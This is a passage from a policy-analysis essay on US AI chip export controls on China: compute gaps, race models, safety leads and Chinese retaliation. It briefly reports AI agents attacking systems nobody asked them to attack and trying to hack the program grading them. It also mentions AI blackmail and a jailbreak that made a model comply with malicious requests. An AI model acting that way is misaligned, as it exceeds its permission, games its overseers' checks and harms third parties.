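Mistral, a French developer that could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, offers a rough comparison. In May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored 135 on the Epoch index, while the updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142. So unrestricted access to chips is not enough to keep up, and a company may lag for lack of money or people. But Mistral is only one company, and China has several large technology firms that could have spent much more on chips without the controls.

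To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how much compute each Chinese developer used every year, including rented chips. Epoch AI says it doesn't have enough data on developers' overall budgets. If the American advantage in compute doubled and Chinese models' lag on unpublished tests did not grow, chips would matter less than the formula implies.

The November 2026 rule creates a better test, because it should hurt companies that rent most of their chips more than those that own them. If Moonshot's releases slow down and those of companies that rent less don't, the controls will be the likely cause. American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so researchers would also have to compare companies that relied on distillation to different degrees. The effect may still be hard to see. The formula predicts that widening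 the American advantage from 8:1 to 11:1 would add less than two months to the lag, and the estimate for Kimi K2.6 alone was uncertain by three months.

### The best model and the number of copies

The controls limit the quality of China's best model less directly than they limit the number of copies it can run. Halving a country's chips adds about three months to its lag, according to the earlier calculation, but it halves the number of copies of a given model the country can run at once.

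Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, so a single copy needs about 30 H20 chips just to hold it in memory. China had perhaps an eighth of America's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so it could run about an eighth as many copies of a model like this. The H20's fast memory would narrow the difference somewhat.

Chinese companies have adapted to this by offering small, cheap models. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports in *Two Loops* (2026) that Chinese developers have organised around open models and rapid adoption across the economy, while leading American developers have concentrated on models that need enormous amounts of compute. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in the month to early October 2026. But its popularity is weak evidence about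 China's supply of chips, because anyone can download an open model and run it on American hardware.

American developers already use their models to speed up AI research, and a company with more chips can run more copies of its models for this work. Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow over the next few years, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

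## Did the controls make catastrophe less likely?

The controls probably made catastrophe a little less likely. The best freely downloadable models are mostly Chinese, and the controls seem to have delayed them by a few months. The controls also helped American developers stay ahead, which gave them some time for safety work, but the developers have used little of it and no federal law makes them use it. How much a few months help depends on when AI systems become more capable than people and how hard such systems will be to control.

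### Less capable models for misuse

Criminals and terrorists can get hold of many Chinese models because the developers often publish the weights. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that by 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The paper also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models.

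An American open-weight model is as easy to misuse as an equally capable Chinese one, because refusals are easy to train away. The comparison therefore overstates how much nationality matters. Chip controls help mainly by slowing Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open models. If the controls account for about three of the seven months by which Chinese models trail, then an open model able to help with a cyberattack or a pathogen arrives about three months later because of them.

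A three-month delay can be useful in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Each month before attackers can download a comparable model gives defenders time to fix more flaws. The gain is smaller for machines that nobody updates, and smaller still in biology, where developing a vaccine or better screening usually takes much longer than three months.

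Chip shortages may also have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their models' weights, because a company without enough chips to serve many customers can still win users by letting them run its model themselves. Anthropic thinks the leading Chinese developers are now starting to keep their best models private. If they continue, that could reduce misuse more than a few months' delay would.

### The lead as time for caution

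Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known safety argument for the controls in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025. If the United States and China were neck and neck, he said, both would have every reason to keep pushing ahead. But if America were two years ahead, its developers could perhaps spend six months of that lead making their systems safe and still be in front. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by slowing its rival, but only slowing its rival leaves more time for safety work. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

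A small mathematical model shows what this argument assumes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They describe each team with three numbers:

- Capability, c, is the team's skill at building AI. The model draws it at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
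- The safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and each team chooses its own.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so a team with capability c and precautions s scores c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

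Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. In equilibrium, according to Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is

s = Δ ÷ e,

or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an average payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is s × (1 − e). The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ is no more than s × (1 − e), which is true for any s up to Δ ÷ e. If the leader's safety level is higher than that, the follower does better by undercutting it.

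With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Changing the two numbers gives:

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |

In this model, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, but doubling enmity as well cancels the gain. The controls therefore lower risk only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If they lengthened the American lead from four months to seven, and months of lead are proportional to Δ, enmity could rise by up to three-quarters, say from 0.4 to 0.7, before the benefit disappeared. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. The relevant enmity is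 therefore how much Beijing would mind an American victory, which the controls themselves may have changed.

The model assumes that there is one race with one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it leaves out risks such as terrorists using an AI system that came second.

### Fewer developers at the frontier

The same model gives a reason to want fewer competitors. When all teams know each other's capabilities and µ is smaller than e, the chance of disaster with n teams, averaged over all possible leads, is

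1 − µ ÷ (e × (n + 1)).

With µ = 0.6 and e = 0.8, the chance is 75% for two teams, 87.5% for five and about 89% for six. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show that keeping out one more team makes little difference when several are already racing. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

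In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company, DeepSeek. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have since joined DeepSeek, so the controls did not stop Chinese developers from following closely. Amodei said the controls were never really designed to keep a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but he thought they could keep one from getting a million.

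The controls may still have kept a Chinese company from taking the lead, since a Chinese technology giant with a million H100s might have done so. But that company would have joined a race in which several American companies were already competing hard.

### The nearest rival is usually American

In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the next team. For an American developer, that team is usually another American one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chip controls on China can widen the gap with Chinese models but not the gap between American companies, so if OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic, a longer Chinese lag gives Anthropic little extra room to slow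 down on its own.

A Chinese developer could still set the limit if it were much more willing to take risks to avoid losing. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers and investors whatever happens in China.

Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the companies in the West "can all be brought under the same law", whereas there is no such authority over the United States and China. If a law made every American developer take the same precautions, their nearest rival outside the law would be Chinese, and they could all use the extra months that the controls gained. Without such a law, each company can use only its own much shorter lead over other American companies.

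The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips but did not adopt domestic rules that would have let American companies slow down together. This is the main weakness in the safety case for the controls as they have worked so far.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, makes the fullest recent case for tighter controls. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese developers stay only a few months behind by using smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Anthropic argues that a close race would pressure companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments hesitate to regulate. It also argues that the United States could engage China on safety more easily from a position of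 strength.

The claim about testing fits the race model, but the size of the promised lead is less certain. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China. By the earlier formula, with its fifteenfold yearly rate of progress, that ratio gives a lead of

12 × ln(11) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 10.6 months,

and that assumes Chinese developers stop distilling American models altogether. At a slower rate of fivefold a year, the same ratio would give about 18 months. Anthropic argues that compute advantages compound, because companies with more chips also find better algorithms. That is plausible, especially once models do much of the research. But if the whole field speeds up, a given advantage in chips also translates into fewer months.

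Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it advocates. It competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, and the distillation it wants to punish copies its own product. It also buys chips that would otherwise be available to Chinese customers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the AI race, preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. This interest is a good reason to be sceptical of the lead Anthropic promises and to check what the company would do with it. But it does not refute the argument, and the jailbreaking results came from a government laboratory.

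The paper gives few details on that. It asks Washington to tighten the chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. None of these would require an American developer to test a model or delay a training run. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly filled this gap by proposing a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei still wanted to keep the export controls.

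### What precautions cost

Scott Alexander argues in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the United States can easily afford safety rules. The main American bills he considers would require steps such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model can help kill large numbers of people. He estimates that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo Research about $15 million; both are non-profits that test models. He allows $25 million for a large developer to do similar work, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a future GPT-6.

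That is at most a tenth of a percent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the cost to about 1%, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. A tenfold advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8-fold. At the fifteenfold rate of progress, this costs

12 × ln(10 ÷ 9.8) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.09 months,

or less than three days.

Chip exports matter far more on the same scale. Alexander cites a projection that selling China advanced chips freely would cut the American advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. If it fell from 10 times to two, the US would lose about seven months. He finds it odd that some people who oppose safety rules because of China also support selling it chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

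Alexander's figures also weaken the argument that America needs a long lead before it can regulate. America could have adopted rules that shortened its lead by three days even if that lead were only one month, so such rules did not depend on the controls.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). No chip control has given America a lead that long. A longer lead is most useful for precautions that take between a few weeks and a year. For example, a developer might hold back a model for three months to study why it deceives its users.

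### Has anyone spent the lead?

The clearest example came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related work.

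The six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, close to the quarter that Amodei suggested giving up in 2025. But the AI Futures Project's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The company stopped one training run but continued its research, so it can start in January with better methods than it had in November. Two to three days is about 3% of the three months that the controls may have added to China's lag.

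But that estimate of lost time doesn't measure any gain in safety. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in those six weeks, the risk could fall even if the next model arrives on almost the same date.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement for the whole industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated what such waits would achieve, as did Lifland:

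| Waiting period | Delay, according to Lifland | Delay, according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones | 126 days to superintelligence |

Both used the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement adds little confidence. A 60-day wait delays progress by only a few months because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. Even so, the wait would use up much of a seven-month lead over China, and it is the kind of precaution for which such a lead would matter. Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

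Some readers doubted that Anthropic was giving up anything. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had finished pretraining one set of models and was now shifting chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another guessed that American companies were less worried about China because they had made distillation harder and Chinese developers were falling behind. If that guess is right, the delay is a case where a lead allowed a company to be more cautious, though defences against distillation would deserve at least as much credit as chip controls.

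Caution of this kind is still voluntary, because the United States has no binding federal safety standards for frontier models. The US lead in computing power has not ended the political argument against such standards. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). A slightly larger lead may not make politicians willing to regulate if an eightfold one does not.

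*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of the companies signed in July, also warns that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

### Risks made in America

The controls are aimed at Chinese developers, but American companies build the most capable models. If the main danger is that developers lose control of such a model, an American company will probably be the first to do so. Mok (2026) reports in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

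Amodei himself gives some of the best evidence for this objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. Less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

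This is in tension with earlier arguments for the controls. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, used an example of AI blackmail to tell Congress that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Amodei wrote in the September essay that described the swarm that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Bauschard (2026) quotes this passage in *The Race to What?* and objects that Amodei treats AI as likely to escape human control in one part of the essay and as an obedient weapon of states in another.

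Supporters of the controls can reply that even if the first group of developers is reckless, a second group with weaker safeguards would add to the danger. The published safety tests suggest that Chinese developers do have weaker safeguards. But in that case the controls reduce only the added risk and not the largest one, which comes from the first group. They may even have increased that risk slightly, because some of the chips Nvidia could not sell to China went to American buyers. At the fifteenfold rate of progress, the extra compute could have brought the American frontier forward by one to four weeks.

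Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy, which is to lead the field and get competitors to copy its safety practices. He argues that a leading company also gives competitors a reason to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

### When superintelligence arrives

The value of the controls depends heavily on how soon one expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. In a January 2026 article that Brookings discusses, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards it or level off for a long time. If it was within reach, they wanted controls on every part of the chip supply chain, "to the limits of enforceability". The Brookings commentary accepted this framing but said in February that scaling had hit a wall, so the main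 effect of strict controls would be to shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market.

Later events in 2026 went against Brookings and, by its own test, strengthened the case for strict controls. By September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

But that test measures who wins the race. Brookings described a scenario in which American companies reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent economic and military advantage. If nobody can reliably control superintelligence, reaching it first offers no protection. An argument that the controls improve safety also needs an estimate of how much work remains before developers can build superintelligence safely.

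If superintelligence arrives by 2030, China will not have caught up in chipmaking by then, so the controls will be near their most effective and their tendency to speed up China's own chip industry will matter little. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, which he called "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would end by 2030 at the latest. A few extra months could be very valuable if developers use them and the remaining safety problems are small enough to solve in that time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. But if Lifland is right that many years are needed, a lead of seven months or even two years will not be enough without an agreement with China.

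If superintelligence is 15 or 20 years away, delaying 2026's models by three months will hardly affect the risk of losing control of it. By then China may make its own advanced chips, and Washington may have used up its leverage during a period that wasn't decisive. The controls' protection against misuse depends much less on when superintelligence arrives, because a model can help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen long before it surpasses people at everything else.

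## Did the controls speed up the race?

The controls pushed Chinese companies to buy more Chinese chips, and Beijing responded to some of the controls by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. There is good evidence for both effects, but much less that the controls made American developers go faster. Nobody can yet tell whether they made a war over Taiwan more likely. The race also began well before the controls did in October 2022. China had planned to replace foreign chips since at least 2006, and by 2018 an American technology company was warning Congress about Chinese competitors.

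### China's plans before October 2022

The Chinese government called for self-sufficiency in chips in a 2006 science plan, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the industry, usually called the Big Fund. In 2015 it published the industrial programme Made in China 2025. Tiffert, of the Hoover Institution, gives its targets as 40% self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025. A technical roadmap from the same year called for China to make its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. The roadmap came out nearly four years before the Dutch government cancelled the licence to ship such a machine to SMIC.

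American pressure then made the goal more urgent. In April 2018 the United States stopped sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and in 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei. CSIS calls these controls a landmark for China's national security officials. Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said after the ZTE ban that China could not compete without its own microchips and operating systems, however advanced its mobile payments were. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from YMTC's production, although no significant US control applied to it yet. Venture capitalists also turned to chips in 2018 and 2019, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China.

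American export controls strengthened China's drive for self-sufficiency, but they had already been doing so for four years when the AI chip rules took effect in October 2022. Blaming those rules would require evidence of a further change after that date.

### Did China spend more afterwards?

The Big Fund, however, grew at much the same pace in the five years around the AI chip rules as in the five years before. It raised about $20 billion in 2014 and $32 billion in 2019, an increase of 60%. The third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), 50% more than the second. The controls may have affected what the money was for, since MERICS expects the third round to concentrate on AI chips and high-end equipment. The first two rounds had produced some successful companies and some scandals, and an analyst quoted by Fortune (2024) read the size of the third as a sign that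 Beijing had become more confident of making progress.

Purchases of chipmaking machines changed much more. The industry association SEMI publishes yearly sales by region, and the table draws on its reports for 2021 (SEMI, 2022), 2022 (SEMI, 2023) and 2025 (SEMI, 2026), with exact recent figures from its Japanese counterpart, SEAJ (2026):

| Year | Sales to China (billion dollars) | World sales (billion dollars) | China's share |
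|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18.7 | 71.2 | 26% |
| 2021 | 29.6 | 102.6 | 29% |
| 2022 | 28.3 | 107.6 | 26% |
| 2024 | 49.6 | 117.1 | 42% |
| 2025 | 49.3 | 135.1 | 37% |

Sales of chipmaking machines to China rose by 75% between 2022 and 2024, while sales to the rest of the world fell by about 15%, so a worldwide boom cannot explain the rise. CSIS thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese chipmakers were buying machines early because they expected the US government to tighten the rules every year. In July 2024, the heads of two European toolmakers, ASML and ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought.

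This is good evidence that the controls increased Chinese spending, at least for a while. But much of the money went to foreign toolmakers, and most of the machines were for making older kinds of chips. The figures also include purchases by foreign-owned factories in China.

### Did it build its own industry faster?

Two CSIS publications disagree about this. *The True Impact*, written in late 2024, looks at research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending grew very quickly from 2015, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. One explanation is that these companies were already getting nearly as much government support as they could absorb, while the 2022 rules took away the American parts and engineers they had relied on. The paper concludes that the controls increased China's desire for its own tools, which is not the same as helping it succeed in making them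 sooner. The data leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which may be among the biggest spenders.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) says that the controls "clearly accelerated" the drive. It puts Chinese firms' share of China's chipmaking tool market at 10% to 15% before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The earlier paper counted 9.6% for 2023 and cited another estimate of 15%. The share clearly rose, but the sources probably count different things, because their figures together imply an increase of at least two-thirds from 2023 to 2024.

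The later paper also explains why the controls might have worked where subsidies had not. For decades Beijing had pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but they had resisted because foreign ones were better. By 2025 domestic chips met only about 30% of demand, against a target of 70%. Once a company feared that Washington could cut off its supply, it had a reason to buy worse Chinese chips as insurance. These new customers gave Chinese chipmakers income and a chance to fix their products' faults.

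This effect is probably strongest in AI chips, where the rules directly removed foreign competition. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, and at least nine of them have passed 10,000 shipments or orders. Without the controls, most of their customers would surely have chosen Nvidia. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases now also protect these suppliers.

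China has also done well in industries where no such controls applied. It dominates the production of solar cells and the machines that make them, and its electric car makers learned from Tesla's suppliers and former employees. China therefore did not need American controls to progress quickly, though chipmaking tools are much harder to copy than solar equipment.

Chinese officials present the goal as a long-standing one. People's Daily's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that the electronics plan for 2026 to 2030, published in September 2026, puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first. In Xinhua's *China's five-year plan to elevate electronic information manufacturing sector* (2026), Liu Bin, an official at the industry ministry, says the aim is an "independent and controllable industrial base". Chinese analysts described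 the plan as a move from piecemeal fixes to rebuilding the whole sector. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine with help from former ASML engineers. If the machine works, the controls will have given China more reason to do something it had planned since 2015.

### How China retaliated

China produces most of the world's supply of several minerals that chip and weapons makers need. Its restrictions on them often followed American rules. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* pairs the earlier measures with American ones, and Trivium China (2024), a research firm, gives the dates on which they took effect:

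| Date | Chinese measure | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Limits on purchases from the US memory maker Micron | October 2022 chip rule |
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | October 2022 chip rule |
| December 2023 | Export licences for certain graphite | October 2023 chip rule |
| September 2024 | Export licences for antimony | No major chip rule since October 2023 |
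| December 3, 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | Chip rule of the previous day |
| April 4, 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths | New US tariffs |
| October 9, 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths, battery technology and industrial diamonds | US rule on affiliates of listed companies |

The Micron decision is widely seen as one of the first retaliatory moves, according to AJOT, a shipping trade journal. But it came seven months after the first chip rule, and Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs* points out that China's response stayed relatively restrained for two years. The December 2024 ban is the clearest case of retaliation, because it came within a day and applied only to the United States.

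That ban did less harm than it seemed likely to do. CSIS judged it largely symbolic because China had shipped no unprocessed gallium or germanium to the United States in the previous year. Antimony, a metal used in ammunition, was already scarce. After the licensing rule of September 2024, Chinese shipments had fallen by 97% and prices had risen by 200%. The rare earth controls of April 2025 hurt American importers significantly more than the earlier measures, according to an analysis cited by WITA, a Washington trade association. Pillsbury explains that these controls covered seven elements and products made from them, such as permanent magnets. But China introduced them two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so they are poor evidence of how China responds to chip controls.

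China officially justifies these measures on security grounds. Its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, called the controls of October 2025 "normal actions" to improve its export control system, and said that it would license all compliant exports for civilian use. In the same statement, the ministry complained that Washington had introduced a string of restrictions in just 20 days, including the affiliates rule, and had long abused export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a ministry spokesman presented the October measures partly as a response to the affiliates rule. Some of the measures covered goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology, the same kind of control beyond its borders that Washington used on chips made in Taiwan.

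Retaliation is therefore well documented, but it is only indirectly part of an AI race. A gallium shortage doesn't make anyone train a model sooner, but it can make each government more certain that the other is hostile. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, hostility makes rivals take more risks.

### The affiliates rule and the truce

The affiliates rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, dealt with a gap in the Entity List that had let Chinese companies escape a listing by working through subsidiaries. Any company at least half owned by listed entities would automatically face the same restrictions, according to the Federal Register (2025). BIS added up the stakes of different listed owners, so the rule covered a factory if one listed company held 30% of it and another held 25%.

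MOFCOM said the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies, but BIS expected a one-year suspension to reduce licence applications by only 245. Both figures could be right, because many suppliers would have dropped a doubtful customer rather than apply for a licence.

The rule lasted about six weeks. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, the United States suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and China suspended its October controls in exchange, as China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025) reports. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but the rare earth controls of April 2025 stayed in place.

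Both governments extended the truce in November 2026. On November 9, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed the affiliates rule until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China extended its pause on the October controls that day, also until January 10, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended the suspension of its controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

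The remote-access rule followed on November 19 and, according to Morrison Foerster, also tightened the checks on Chinese-designed chips at foreign factories. On November 24, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until January 27, 2027, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). This suggests that Beijing does not answer every chip control with a mineral control. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that the decision showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force.

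Beijing evidently weighs retaliation against other things it wants, such as a trade deal. It may also have had too little time to respond by November 24, and it can let any of the suspensions lapse in January.

### China as an argument for speed

American companies and politicians have often used competition with China as a reason to avoid regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators in April 2018 that American companies had to be able to innovate in areas such as face recognition or fall behind Chinese competitors. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, citing DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrowing. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same case against a moratorium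 in September 2026.

These statements show that people use the argument, but not that the controls caused them to use it. Zuckerberg's testimony came more than four years before the AI chip rules. The government may have made the argument more respectable by treating advanced chips as a matter of national security. The Action Plan called for both stricter enforcement of the chip controls and less regulation at home.

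But people who dislike the controls use the argument too. The Commerce Department appealed to American dominance when it abandoned the diffusion rule, and David Sacks wanted to sell chips to China in order to hold back Huawei. Anthropic cites competition with China to argue for stricter controls. If people can cite the same rivalry for all these positions, removing the controls would probably not have stopped others from citing it against regulation.

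The controls may even have weakened American companies' case somewhat. OpenAI's warning followed the success of a Chinese model, and the controls probably delayed such models by a few months. If China had been able to get as many Nvidia chips as it wanted, the companies would have had more evidence to cite.

Lost sales to China may also have left American chip companies with less money for research, which would have slowed the race. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study that found no harm to innovation at 30 companies.

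Beijing objects to the politics of the chip controls as well as to the rules themselves. In July 2026, senators planned to add three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

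### Clare's questions about war

A week after the first rule, Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how it would affect the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (poppinfresh, 2022), he wondered whether the rule would delay Chinese AI by years or by decades, whether it would make war more likely, and whether the tension would harm cooperation on pandemics and climate change.

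Clare thought the controls could both raise and lower the risk of war. If they split the chip industry in two, a war would disrupt less trade, so each side might be more willing to risk one. But he noted that the evidence that trade promotes peace is "surprisingly mixed".

The controls could also make war less likely for some years if they postpone the moment when China overtakes the United States. This argument depends on the theory that war is most likely around the time when a rising power overtakes the leading one. The leader may want to fight while it still can, and the challenger may feel strong enough to demand more. Clare did not know which effect was larger.

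A calculation with chips shows how fragile the delay could be. Suppose that China's stock of AI chips grew twice as fast as America's, so that the ratio between them halved every year. Starting from an American advantage of 4 to 1, China would catch up in

ln(4) ÷ ln(2) = 2 years,

and from 8 to 1 it would take three. The controls would have bought a year. But if they also provoked China into growing 2.8 times as fast as America, it would catch up from 8 to 1 in

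ln(8) ÷ ln(2.8) ≈ 2 years,

and the gain would disappear. In 2026 China was falling further behind in chips, so it was not close to overtaking America by this measure. National power also depends on much more than chips. And a government that expects to fall further behind may see a reason to act early, which the theory of overtaking leaves out.

Commenters on Clare's post disagreed about almost everything. One, aogara, thought the rule would slow Chinese AI by a few years but "definitely" raise the chance of war, because Washington had designed it to prepare for one. Aogara also expected the United States to lose influence, since it could no longer use chips to press China for safety standards, and thought this loss would matter more if advanced AI was still a long way off.

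Geoffrey Miller, who had taught online classes at a Chinese university, thought Beijing would take the rule as a sign that it was in an arms race. If Americans wanted China to redouble its investment in AI, he wrote, "this seems like a great way to do it". He added that he was far from an expert on China, and that many of his students already treated learning about AI as a patriotic duty.

Another commenter, ofer, questioned the assumption that Chinese institutions cared less about AI risk. In 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published principles that called for cooperation to "avoid malicious AI race" and for research on the risks of superintelligence. Aogara replied that OpenAI and DeepMind were openly concerned about such risks and that he would rather they got there first. Thomas Kwa pointed out that fewer competitors, a greater chance of an American winner and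 more conflict all affect safety, but in different directions.

Four years later, aogara's estimate of the delay looks too high, since the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by only months. Miller was right about the signal, but the Big Fund's steady growth suggests that Beijing had already received it. The disagreement about war has not changed since Clare wrote about it.

### Would China fight over Taiwan's chips?

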